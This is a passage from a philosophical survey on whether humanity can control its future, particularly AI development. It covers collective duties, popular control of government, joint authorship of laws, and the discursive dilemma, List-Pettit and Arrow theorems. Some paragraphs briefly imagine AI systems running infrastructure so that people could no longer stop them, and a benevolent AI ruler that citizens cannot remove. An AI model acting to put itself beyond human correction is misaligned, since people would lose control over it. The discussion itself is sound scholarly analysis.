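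Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, agrees that the bystanders should have acted but thinks individual duties can explain why. Each should have watched for what the others were doing and joined in. This works because we can presume that everyone in the car wants the attack to stop, and it is fairly obvious how to stop it. Climate change differs on both counts. The necessary roles are varied, and people acting separately would be unlikely to find them. Schwenkenbecher, who defends joint duties in simple cases, says that ordinary people's duties to address problems like world poverty are often collective only in a very weak sense. The subway case therefore gives little support to the idea that humanity has duties.

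In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe argues that humanity's lack of agency is not a good reason to deny that obligations can fall on everyone together. As Lawford-Smith describes the view, those who bear an obligation need not be those who have to fulfil it. The world's population could bear a duty to relieve poverty, and individuals would then have to coordinate to relieve it. In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, Wringe (2020) also rejects a common argument that such duties would demand the impossible, because he thinks it relies on a version of "ought implies can" that does not suit cases in which many people act together.

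Others combine the collective and individual levels. According to Collins, Elizabeth Cripps holds that there are both collective and individual climate obligations, and Tracy Isaacs argues that a group's responsibility can exist alongside that of its members. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, notes that people readily blame groups, such as those who knew the risks of greenhouse gases and did nothing. He suggests elsewhere that basic duties might belong only to unified agents, while other groups have duties derived from those of their members.

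These views are similar in practice. Lawford-Smith says that she and Wringe agree on the outcome, since both want individuals to organise. They disagree about whether a duty of humanity explains why individuals should do this, or whether the good they could achieve is enough. A person deciding whether to organise could probably leave that question open.

Lawford-Smith denies that unorganised groups have duties, and unlike Collins she also denies that they have abilities, which matters more for control. One normally tests an ability by asking whether someone would succeed if they tried, and it is hard to say what it would mean for "university students" to try to protest. Suppose a hundred people each drop litter into a small lake on a hundred successive days, and the pollution finally kills the fish. Each is responsible for some litter, but Lawford-Smith thinks no person or group involved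 had a duty not to kill the fish or controlled the outcome.

She accepts the uncomfortable consequence that one may regret the harm but not call it avoidable. Wringe (2025) seems right to resist this in *What Can We Do?*, which argues that people who could have helped to prevent a harm may appropriately feel a kind of collective regret, even if no existing agent could have prevented it, provided that they could have formed an agent that could. Collins's account of ability also supports this view. Each of the hundred could have taken their litter home, and the fish would then have lived. The harm was therefore avoidable in a fairly ordinary sense, which doesn't imply that anyone controlled the lake.

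Where no organised group exists, Lawford-Smith recommends two remedies. First, people can become more responsive to one another. She imagines prisoners in a labour camp who cannot communicate but are all prepared to die for freedom, so that one act of resistance sets off an uprising. Second, people have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act, by signalling that they will cooperate if others do, responding to such signals, and persuading others. She concedes that everyone might do this and still fail to agree on aims or leaders. Responsiveness can get the prisoners out of the camp because they already share that goal, but it gives them no way to decide what to do once they are free.

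### Goals that nobody set

Chin and colleagues are more willing to say that humanity is in control. They concede that no person or body has authority over humanity, that its objectives are unstated, and that nobody designed its control loop. In their account, humanity's goals arise without anyone setting them, as billions of people and many institutions trade, compete and spread ideas. Yet they describe control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future, and believe humanity has largely been in control throughout history.

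It isn't obvious how humanity can set its own goals if nobody chooses them. One answer is that individuals don't always choose their goals deliberately either. Chin and colleagues observe that beliefs and values a person never consciously chose can shape what they pursue. Someone who grew up in a family of doctors may want to be a doctor long before deciding to become one. So a goal's origin alone doesn't prevent it from being humanity's own. But the would-be doctor can later notice that medicine makes her miserable and choose to do something else. For an emergent goal to count as humanity's, humanity would need a comparable way to give it up.

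Chin and colleagues interpret the growth of Christianity in third-century Rome, one of their historical examples, as a population adopting better goals for society. During the Plague of Cyprian, pagans often abandoned the sick, while Christians cared for them and more people survived. In Collins's terms, however, many individuals made decisions about their own faith without the population making one. The result may have been an improvement, but the same process could have spread a harmful creed if its followers had happened to survive more often.

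Chin and colleagues apply a stricter standard to governments. They count a government as unable to set goals if it is too deadlocked to pass any bill, even though it still exists. By the same standard, humanity should be further from setting goals than a deadlocked parliament is, because the parliament still has a rule under which its next successful vote will count and humanity has no such rule.

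Chin and colleagues' worry about AI also requires a stricter standard. Recommender systems and chatbots increasingly influence which ideas reach people. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. If AI systems had such effects on billions of people, humanity's goals might drift from those it would choose.

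But if any goal that emerges from human interaction counts as one humanity has set, then so do the goals that emerge from these feeds, and humanity has lost no control. Calling the drift a loss of control requires distinguishing goals that happen to spread from goals people would endorse on reflection. Doing so takes some way to find out what eight billion people would endorse, which brings back the problem of a decision procedure.

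Chin and colleagues also mention goals that someone did set, such as the United Nations' development goals and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments negotiated and adopted these, perhaps on humanity's behalf, and could do so because they already had procedures for setting goals. Emergent goals are therefore better described as directions humanity is heading in. These directions may be good, and people may welcome them, but nobody has set them in the sense that control requires.

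### Ability without control

In Collins's sense, humanity can keep the Earth habitable and can also make it uninhabitable, but nothing at the level of humanity chooses between these outcomes. The outcome depends on what individuals, companies and states decide, and on how their decisions happen to combine. To control the outcome, an agent would have to choose one and make it reasonably likely that enough people did their part.

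Humanity could lose abilities to AI even if the critics mentioned by Chin and colleagues are right that people cannot lose control because they never had it. AI development currently depends on engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, so there is a pattern of human behaviour that would stop it. If AI systems came to run the mines, factories and power stations without human help, perhaps no such pattern would remain. People would then be unable to stop AI development even if all of them wanted to. They might also lose the chance to organise themselves into a group that could decide.

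A few governments could choose between outcomes before all of humanity is organised, if they controlled enough of the world's chips. Everyone else's part, like Carol's, would be to stay out of the way. Humanity would then have the ability to stop, in Collins's sense, but those governments would have the control. Other people would share in that control to the extent that they could direct their governments.

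## Whether a people can control its government without being one agent

Several philosophers argue that citizens can control a state together without forming an agent of their own. The difficulty is that to direct its government, a people would have to want something from it and have some way to get it. A state can form plans and carry them out through its ministries and courts, but its citizens disagree about taxes, wars and schools, and nobody reconciles their opinions into a consistent view. If citizens can control a state despite this, perhaps humanity could control its future in the same way.

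### Influence and direction

Pettit's account of popular control starts from his idea of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if they never do. If an employer can fire a worker for her political opinions, she speaks freely only with the employer's permission. The state can protect her from the employer, but it can also interfere in her life far more than the employer could. Pettit therefore wants citizens to control the state so that it does not dominate them.

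*Democratic control*, a chapter of Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2013), treats control as influence that pushes something in a particular direction. In an example from the book, someone who stands in an intersection waving his hands influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer in the same spot controls the traffic by giving it a pattern. Pettit argues that citizens should have equal shares in an influence over policy that works and does not depend on the government's goodwill. This influence should also push policy in a direction that they are all actually disposed to accept, except for people who refuse to live on equal terms with others, such as zealots who demand privileges for their own religion.

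It is hard to see what direction hedge fund managers and assembly-line workers would all accept. Pettit relies on public argument to find one. If politicians have to defend their proposals with reasons that everyone considers relevant, they will gradually establish shared norms, and governments will have to drop policies that violate those norms. But Ingham (2015) points out in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* that a policy can respect every norm that all citizens share and still be acceptable to none of them, because each also holds norms that others reject. Shared norms may therefore limit what a government does without giving it a direction that anyone likes.

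Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, sets a test that seems easier to pass. Suppose the government decides to build a prison in someone's backyard. She may hate the decision, but if she has an equal share in an adequate system of control, she has good reason to think it was tough luck. The system would have produced the same decision even if no official had been hostile or indifferent to her. To make this possible, citizens uphold a right to leave the country, laws that treat like cases alike, independent courts, and elections. They can also challenge decisions in the courts, in the media or on the streets. Pettit offers this sketch to show that the idea is coherent, and leaves open how well real institutions could achieve it.

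### Having only a say

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff doubt that democracy makes anyone self-governing. Someone choosing a career decides the outcome, whereas a voter has only a say in the result, which would almost always have been the same without that vote. Since this is true of every voter, no outcome is up to any citizen. Kolodny thinks the state's power would stop being alien to a citizen only if its commands somehow became commands that she gave herself. The philosopher David Estlund likewise describes democracy as a pattern of subjection, in which each person is subject to the citizens collectively.

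Kolodny and Viehoff value democracy for its equality. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff begins from the common view that democracy is best because it gives citizens an equal say in making the laws. He thinks equal power helps make possible a relationship among citizens that resembles friendship. Kolodny thinks it helps prevent some people from ranking below others. By Kolodny's formal standard, two citizens have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally probable. He admits this assumption is unrealistic. Members of a permanent minority could meet the standard and still lose every vote, so equal influence of this kind does not amount to much control.

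Pettit agrees that no citizen can turn the state's commands into her own. Citizens disagree about what the state should do, so they can constrain it only together. This view gives up the demand for individual control, and it leaves open what any single citizen gains when the people as a whole control the state.

### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, try to explain what the citizen gains. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who understands autonomy as being the author of one's own life. A person is the author of her career, for example, if it expresses her own intentions. They concede that a country's laws cannot express the individual intentions of millions of people who disagree. They also decline to treat "the People" as a group agent with a will of its own, because it would be mysterious how such an agent's autonomy could make its members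 more autonomous.

Instead, Lovett and Zuehl argue that people can be joint authors of something that expresses their joint intentions. If a couple decide together to paint their house blue and then do it, both are authors of its colour, although neither chose it alone. Lovett and Zuehl adapt Bratman's theory of shared intention, keeping its requirement that people aim to act together and have compatible plans. Most members must also be disposed to do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs. Bratman's theory normally requires everyone to know about these attitudes, but Lovett and Zuehl think this is too much to ask of a large group.

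Their main political example is the creation of Social Security in the United States. They suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters wanted to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and would do so if enough others might join them. If these attitudes helped elect Roosevelt and a Democratic Congress, which passed the law in 1935, those voters were its joint authors.

Lovett and Zuehl require citizens' intentions to help cause the policy, since approving of it is not enough. They answer the objection about single votes by distinguishing a partial cause from a decisive one. A vote for the winner contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. But people who like the policies of a dictator they could not remove have not authored those policies. A legislature chosen by lottery also fails the requirement, because the intentions of its few hundred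 members would help cause the laws but those of nearly everybody else would not.

Joint authors also need real alternatives. The labourers who built the pyramids could not have decided together to build cubes or go back to their farms, because anyone who tried to organise this would have been killed. The American soldiers who liberated France may all have shared the goal, but the privates could not have coordinated to invade Belgium instead. Lovett and Zuehl therefore deny that the labourers or the privates governed themselves.

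The account fits some voters better than others. Many people vote from duty or loyalty and would do so even if their candidate had no chance, so they lack the responsiveness that a joint intention requires. Lovett and Zuehl also imagine what Democratic voters had in mind in 1932, and showing that those voters thought this way would require historical evidence.

### Disagreement and size

If only the people whose shared intention produced a law count as its authors, then the losing side seems to govern nothing. Lovett and Zuehl accept that winners enjoy more self-government than losers, and that permanent minorities enjoy relatively little. But most losers have won before, and a new government changes only some of the laws it inherits, so they remain joint authors of many laws still in force. People who disagree about details may also share an intention about the general character of a policy.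 For example, British citizens might argue over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service while all intending that it exist. Losers can even be joint authors of the fact that their country decides such things democratically, although Lovett and Zuehl think this falls far short of authoring the decisions.

Lovett and Zuehl argue that a citizen with one vote among 300 million can still be an author in more than name, because authorship is not proportional to individual influence. In their view, it depends on how much influence the joint intention has, and that influence does not shrink when more people share the intention. Each person must make some causal contribution, but it can be tiny.

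Lovett and Zuehl object to letting the whole country vote on whom someone should marry, even if voting would make her a joint author of the result, because she would often lose. And if she won, she would be the author of her marriage only because enough other people happened to agree with her. This is a good reason to leave marriages to individuals, but it also shows that joint authorship is fragile in politics, where every member of a majority depends on the others in the same way.

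*Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld 2018) also modifies Bratman's theory to fit a large society. Citizens could share a policy of deciding fundamental questions only by reasons that all of them can share, whatever their religion or philosophy. Neufeld holds that they would then form a kind of corporate moral agent, which he calls a civic people. His account therefore secures unity through a group agent, which Lovett and Zuehl had hoped to avoid.

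### An algorithm that writes perfect laws

Lovett and Zuehl support their view with a thought experiment in which a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A country could replace its legislature with this algorithm. They accept that a society as unjust as ours has weighty reasons to do so, but they think it would lose something important about democracy.

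Inequality cannot explain the loss, because everyone would be equally powerless. Coercion cannot explain it either, if only agents can coerce people and the algorithm is not an agent. The results are assumed to be excellent, so they cannot explain it. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that the citizens have lost joint authorship of their laws. They compare this to living under a constitution that nobody can change, which seems undemocratic even though its writers are dead and have no power over anyone. Kolodny would reply that such a constitution is objectionable only if its effects are bad.

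People's unease about the algorithm is weak evidence on its own, because they may doubt that any lawmaker could be perfect and so worry about mistakes that the example rules out. But most people would also want to choose their own spouse even if someone else could choose better, which makes it more plausible that they value authorship apart from its results.

Rule by a benevolent AI would involve the same loss and perhaps a further one. If the AI were an agent that could change its mind, citizens would live well only as long as it stayed benevolent, and Pettit would say that it dominated them. If it could only follow fixed rules, it might not dominate anyone, but the citizens still would not make their own laws.

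An AI might instead try to give people whatever they wanted, but Lovett and Zuehl doubt that people express their intentions when a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil them. They also deny that a law expresses people's will merely because those people would have supported it if better informed. They make that point about legislatures chosen by lottery, but it applies equally to an AI that predicts what people would want on reflection.

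Citizens might also vote to install the AI and keep the power to remove it. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies whose elders rule only as long as the community accepts them. The members jointly author the fact that the elders rule, but usually not what the elders decide. Citizens who could easily switch off the AI would be in a similar position. If they lost that power, even a very popular AI would be like the dictator whom nobody can remove. This does not show that refusing AI government would be right, because someone who favours handover could accept that people would lose joint authorship and still think that preventing disease and injustice matters more.

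### Citizens who know little and follow their leaders

Authorship also depends on people's state of mind when they choose. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett (2020) argues that people cannot govern themselves well if they are ignorant, reason badly about politics, or take their opinions from politicians. In 1954 fewer than half of Americans could name even one branch of their government. When the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge let people choose which arguments about gun control to read, most chose arguments for their own side and ended up with more extreme views.

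Gabriel Lenz studied surveys that questioned the same people before and after an issue became prominent. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting Americans invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. About 70 per cent of the public had supported the idea before the candidates debated it. Almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position then adopted it. In a separate experiment, American state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them. Stating the legislator's position alone changed some constituents' minds, and adding more arguments made no difference.

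Lovett compares an ignorant voter to a graduate who has to choose between banking and philosophy while knowing almost nothing about either. She can choose, but not very autonomously. Being free to find out more does not solve the problem, since her choice would still be less autonomous if she had known a great deal about both careers and then voluntarily taken a pill to forget it. Influence from others need not reduce autonomy if it works by giving people good reasons, but Lovett thinks political leaders more often exploit their supporters' wish to believe that their own side is right.

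These findings weaken the case against the algorithm. Lovett notes that giving power to experts would not make citizens more autonomous, but that if citizens have little autonomy to lose, there is less reason to refuse to do it. One could say the same of giving power to an AI. But the evidence does not show that voters have no autonomy. Larry Bartels estimated that votes in American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 differed by an average of about ten percentage points from those that fully informed voters would have cast. Voting at random would have produced a difference of about twenty points.

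### Whether the people would dominate each citizen

Thomas Simpson objects to Pettit's whole approach in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they must also be strong enough to interfere with any individual, so they dominate everyone. Popular control would then replace domination by the state with domination by the people. Kolodny has taken up the same objection.

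*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) reconstructs Simpson's argument and replies to it. (This is Frank Lovett, not the Adam Lovett who wrote about joint authorship and ignorant voters.) People in a functioning democracy seldom have to resist a government that breaks the constitution, so their power to resist belongs to a group that could act together but is not now doing so. Simpson infers that other such groups must have powers too. For example, the customers in a café could join forces and throw out whoever walks in, and only their self-restraint prevents it. Pettit does not think a master's self-restraint makes a slave free, so he would have to conclude that the customers dominate everyone who enters.

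Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that people need more than strength and numbers to act together. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her together. Two neighbours who both want to attack her still cannot do it together unless each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious plan, such as a place to meet. Asking around for a partner would be risky, because most people would be horrified. Where people have this knowledge and a plan, they can dominate someone without acting. A Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century might know that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help force him out.

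This idea of ability is stricter than the one Collins defends. On her account, the customers in an ordinary café may well be able to throw someone out, since they lack only the will. Frank Lovett and Pettit's idea is more useful for understanding control, because people who must first find one another and make a plan may act too late to stop anything.

The people of a healthy democracy can resist an abusive government because they expect others to support a protest and have civic groups that can organise it. The same expectations and groups make it hard to organise an attack on a random individual, who would probably find defenders. In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes the people as a team that can take up a plan for checking the state but, unlike a company or a state, lacks the means to make whatever plans it likes.

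That reply is convincing for random individuals but weaker for unpopular minorities, because a majority may already have the mutual knowledge and the plan needed to act against them. A majority that controls the government can also use the state to do what it could not organise without it. Pettit would rely on courts and constitutional limits to prevent this, but he also relies on the people to uphold those limits.

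### When the people is everyone alive

These accounts make it plausible that the people of a single country can exercise some control without being an agent. Their government makes the detailed plans, and they can replace or resist it when they object. Humanity as a whole has no government. People's purchases, votes and protests affect companies and states around the world, but this is closer to influence than to control, because nothing combines the effects into a direction for humanity.

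Suppose an American company releases a model that puts a translator in Lagos out of work. Even if nobody wished her harm, her situation fails Pettit's tough-luck test. She had no share in a system that could have decided otherwise, so she cannot see her loss as the result of a fair procedure that happened to go against her.

Of these arguments, Lovett and Zuehl's answer about size applies best to humanity as a whole. If 300 million people can share an intention without weakening it, eight billion might be able to as well. The causal requirement is much harder to meet. Suppose nearly everyone wanted to delay superintelligence, but the leading governments delayed it only because they feared one another's armies. People would have got what they wanted, but they would not be its authors, because their wishes did not cause the delay. They could become joint authors without a world government if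 pressure they put on their own governments helped cause the delay. But people who cannot influence their rulers would be left out, however strongly they agreed.

Disagreement would also be greater. Lovett and Zuehl think that smaller communities are often better at self-government because they contain fewer disagreements, which is a good reason to leave schools to towns or regions. But local control doesn't help with a superintelligence that could affect everyone, wherever its developers lived. Neufeld's shared reasons don't easily solve this problem, because he draws them from the public culture of a democratic society, and humanity as a whole has no such culture.

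A worldwide team is easier to imagine than a worldwide agent. Frank Lovett and Pettit use a consumer boycott as an example of people acting together for a limited purpose, and a boycott can have members in many countries. But to stop a dangerous project, people would need a workable plan and would need to know that enough others would join them, and many live under governments that punish protest. Even a successful team could only block a particular project, and would have no standing way to decide what should happen instead.

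A world government could supply one, but some of Pettit's protections would then stop working. Citizens of an oppressive country can hope to leave, if another state will take them. Under a world government, a constitutional right to leave would be worthless because there would be nowhere to go.

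## Theorems on combining many people's judgments

A worldwide decision procedure would have to combine billions of people's judgments into one set that somebody could act on. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have proved several theorems about how far any procedure can do this. The theorems apply to a committee of three as much as to all of humanity, so a small example can show the difficulty.

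### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose an international board has to decide whether a company may release a new AI system. Its members, Amara, Bruno and Chen, agree that the company may do so if and only if the system is safe and society is ready for it. They vote as follows.

| | The system is safe | Society is ready | The company may release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
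| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the board holds that the system is safe, that society is ready, and that the company may not release the system, which contradicts the rule that all three members accept. This inconsistency, known as the discursive dilemma, arises here because a different majority supports each premise, and only Amara belongs to both.

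The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts, where judges may vote one way on the elements of a case and the other way on the verdict. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) extended it to any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions. In one of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these points, two of the three accept every point, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

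A group can also contradict itself over time. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending. If the party refuses to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to these cuts, but a majority may well reject them. Humanity would risk contradicting itself in the same way if it held a referendum on AI every few years.

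### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that every rule that resembles majority voting in a few basic ways will sometimes have this problem too.

Let *n* people, at least two, judge a set *X* of propositions. *X* includes P, Q, their conjunction P ∧ Q ("P and Q"), and the negation ¬(P ∧ Q). Person *i*'s judgment set *Jᵢ* contains the propositions that *i* accepts. A rule *F* takes everyone's judgment sets and produces a set *J* for the group. List and Pettit assume that each person's set is complete (it takes a side on every question), consistent (it never contains both a proposition and its negation) and deductively closed (it contains whatever follows from its other members, so long as this is in *X*). They then ask for a rule that meets these conditions:

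| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of views that meet the assumptions above | *F*(*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*) exists for every such combination |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which views | *F*(*J₁*, …, *Jₙ*) = *F*(*J*σ(1), …, *J*σ(*n*)) for every reordering σ of the people |
| Systematicity | The group's answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, in the same way for every proposition | There is one function *f* such that *p* ∈ *J* exactly when *f*(*d₁*, …, *dₙ*) = 1, where *dᵢ* = 1 if *p* ∈ *Jᵢ* and 0 otherwise |
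| Rational result | The group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed | For every *p* in *X*, exactly one of *p* and ¬*p* is in *J*; if *J* entails *q* and *q* ∈ *X*, then *q* ∈ *J* |

The theorem is that no such rule exists.

The board's votes are enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the board accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Let P be "the system is safe" and Q be "society is ready". Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept ¬(P ∧ Q), so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, its judgments are inconsistent, because P and Q imply P ∧ Q. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q, which implies P, although it has rejected P.

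The argument extends to any larger odd number of people by adding them in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number, the group may split equally between P ∧ Q and its negation, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

Later theorems are stronger. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) reports a result by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees that dropping anonymity while keeping the other conditions allows only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one person's views. Even if the group may use a different rule for each question, dictatorship is the only option when the questions are connected closely enough and the group must still decide each one separately and adopt any set of views that everybody shares. One proof uses the coalitions whose support is enough to carry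 a proposition. Under these conditions, the people who belong to both of any two such coalitions must also be enough to carry it, and repeating this step eventually leaves a single person.

Majority rule can produce inconsistent judgments only when the questions include at least three propositions that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped, such as P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q). A group that votes on unrelated questions can safely use majority rule for all of them.

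### Ways out and their costs

Real groups reach consistent positions, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options, most of which make the group less responsive to its members.

The board could vote on the premises and derive its decision from the results. The company could then release the system even though two of the three members oppose this. In Pettit's example, the workers would make a sacrifice that none of them wants. The group would be following its members' judgments on the premises and overriding their judgments on the conclusion. Members also have to agree on which questions are the premises. Bruno might be more confident that the system should stay off the market than he is about its safety, and he could reasonably ask the board to give up a premise instead.

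A more general method puts all the questions in order of priority. The group votes on each question in turn unless its earlier answers have already settled it. If the board begins with safety and readiness, it has to allow the release. If it begins with the release and then takes safety, it forbids the release, declares the system safe and must conclude that society isn't ready, which only Bruno believes. If it takes readiness second instead, it must conclude that the system is unsafe. Whoever sets the order can choose between three official positions without changing anyone's mind. List points out that some orders have a good rationale, since constitutional questions plausibly come before ordinary laws, but an agenda-setter may choose an order for worse reasons.

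Some theorists would avoid ranking the questions and choose the consistent position that departs least from the members' answers overall. This seems fair, but it leaves the board with a tie, because each of the three official positions just described conflicts with four of the nine individual answers. The board would need another rule to choose among them.

A supermajority rule guarantees consistency if its threshold is above (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. For the board, *k* is three, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes. Any three majorities of that size share at least one person, so if the board accepted three propositions that were inconsistent together, at least one member would have to accept all three.

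But two votes out of three are no longer enough, so the board is deadlocked and reaches no judgment on anything. If ten propositions were connected in this way, 800 million people could block any judgment by the world's eight billion. Deadlock also favors one side. The company can go ahead if companies may release whatever the board has not forbidden, but not if they need the board's permission.

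The board could also hand the decision to experts. A single expert with consistent views would give the board consistent judgments, but the members' views would no longer count. List and Pettit think company directors have a milder form of this authority, since they keep the company's positions coherent but shareholders can revolt against them. Members keep more influence if the experts step in only when votes conflict, or if members can appeal. But a panel of experts is itself a group, so it can contradict itself as the board did.

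Finally, the board could vote on the release alone and take no official view on safety or readiness. Most members would then get the decision they want. But if the company came back a year later with a safer system, it couldn't tell from the earlier decision whether this was enough, because Chen had objected to the system and Bruno to the state of society. List notes Pettit's argument that people can challenge a group's decisions, or ask it to justify them, only if its judgments are consistent. They can hardly do either when the group has given no reasons.

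A group with an odd number of members can avoid all these drawbacks if its members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are consistent because that person's are. Discussion might produce such an arrangement, but List thinks it more likely in expert panels and ideologically well-ordered societies than in large and diverse electorates, and humanity is the largest and most diverse electorate possible. A procedure that produced such an arrangement by excluding dissenters would not respond to their views.

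### Majorities that go in circles

People who vote on policies often express preferences between options without giving reasons. The difficulty remains even then, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) illustrates Condorcet's paradox with a country at war that can escalate, end the war, or continue as it is. The citizens fall into three groups, any two of which form a majority.

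| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing voters | Escalate | End the war | Continue |
| Doves | End the war | Continue | Escalate |
| Centrists | Continue | Escalate | End the war |

A majority prefers escalating to ending the war, another majority prefers ending it to continuing, and a third prefers continuing to escalating. The example has no Condorcet winner, which would be an option that no majority would exchange for any other. Whatever the government does, most citizens think something else would have been better. When there are at least as many options as people, everyone but one person may prefer some alternative to whatever the government chooses.

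Condorcet's paradox is a form of the discursive dilemma. If we treat each preference as a judgment, such as "ending the war is better than continuing", the majority's judgments are inconsistent. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that generalizes the paradox, roughly as List and Pettit's theorem generalizes the example of the board. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way. Suppose the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Then only a dictatorship can guarantee a group ranking without cycles.

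Ingham concludes that if an account of government responsiveness to citizens covers cases without a Condorcet winner, it must allow for one of three outcomes. The government sometimes treats citizens unequally, chooses an option although everyone prefers another, or abandons a policy because it has become more popular.

Ingham shows how the last of these could happen under Pettit's account of popular control, in which norms that all citizens share constrain the government. Suppose a citizen dislikes the government's policy, then changes her principles and comes to see it as the only acceptable one. In doing so she gives up a norm that everyone had shared, so the norm no longer constrains the government, which can now switch to a policy she has rejected all along. Ingham proves that Pettit's model must sometimes allow such perverse responses unless a single citizen's norms determine policy.

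### Options that differ in several ways

Cycles are not a problem if the options lie along a single line and people like compromise. Suppose a legislature has to set one tax rate, and each member has an ideal rate and prefers rates closer to it on either side. The median member's ideal rate is then a Condorcet winner.

Most important decisions have more than one dimension. A legislature may have to divide a budget between three purposes, for example. Suppose again that its members like compromise, so that a member who finds one division at least as good as a second prefers a mixture of the two to the second. Charles Plott, Richard McKelvey and others showed that a Condorcet winner then almost never exists. When one does exist, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can eliminate it.

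This is because extra dimensions create opportunities for trade. If Amara cares mostly about safety research and Bruno mostly about schools, each can give way on what matters less to them, and they can find a budget that both prefer to the current one. So whatever the existing policy is, some majority nearly always prefers an alternative. Ingham quotes a simpler case from the political theorist Ian Shapiro, in which three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Whatever the division, two of them can vote themselves more by giving the third less.

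A worldwide policy on AI would have many dimensions, including how fast development goes, who inspects the laboratories and how countries share the profits. Much of it could concern how to divide money. If people like compromise in the way the theorems assume, then for any package on offer, there will probably be an alternative that most of humanity prefers.

Some political theorists think that discussion can help get rid of cycles. Ingham describes an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in which deliberation brought people's preferences closer to a single dimension. But those preferences already supported a Condorcet winner, so the experiment did not test whether deliberation can get rid of cycles. People would also have to agree that only one dimension of a problem matters, not just agree on what the dimensions are.

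### Whether the people have a will

The political scientist William Riker drew a drastic conclusion from these theorems in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). Populists, as Riker used the word, hold that the law should be what the people want. If majority preferences are cyclical, the phrase "what the people want" often refers to nothing, so Riker considered populism empty. He thought democracy should only let voters remove officials from office, which gives them an occasional and sometimes random veto.

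Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare. He argued that laboratory experiments had falsified the theorems about voting on issues with several dimensions, because committees in them reached stable decisions where the theorems seemed to predict endless change.

Ingham thinks this reply confuses two meanings of "cycle". Preferences are cyclic if majorities prefer each option to the next and the last to the first, as in the war example. Actual cycling occurs when a group adopts one option after another and returns to the first. The theorems concern preferences and do not predict how anyone will behave. The experimenters had given their subjects cyclic preferences to see what a committee would do, so a stable decision is no evidence that such preferences are rare.

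The distinction matters for control because people can easily mistake stability for consent. The country in the example might continue its war for ten years without changing its policy, even though a majority would prefer to end it throughout that time. It is uncertain how common such situations are. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of cyclic majorities in real electorates, but they studied choices between a few options, while the theorems of Plott and McKelvey apply to continuous choices.

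Ingham argues against Riker that the theorems undermine the elections Riker favoured more than they undermine direct democracy. A taxi driver controls where the taxi goes, even if the driver's preferences are so confused that it goes in circles. The passenger controls the destination only if the driver would go wherever the passenger wanted. Citizens who vote on laws in an assembly are like the driver, because together they can pass any law. Citizens who only elect officials are like the passenger, because their control depends on whether officials respond to what they want, an idea Riker had declared meaningless.

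Elections alone do not ensure such a response. Ingham imagines a country in which only a privileged class runs for office, and all the candidates agree on policies that most people dislike. Voters can remove anyone they wish, but the replacement will do the same things. If humanity ever elected a world parliament, almost no one would hold office, so it would be hard to avoid asking what it means for officials to respond to everyone else.

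### Several majorities in control at once

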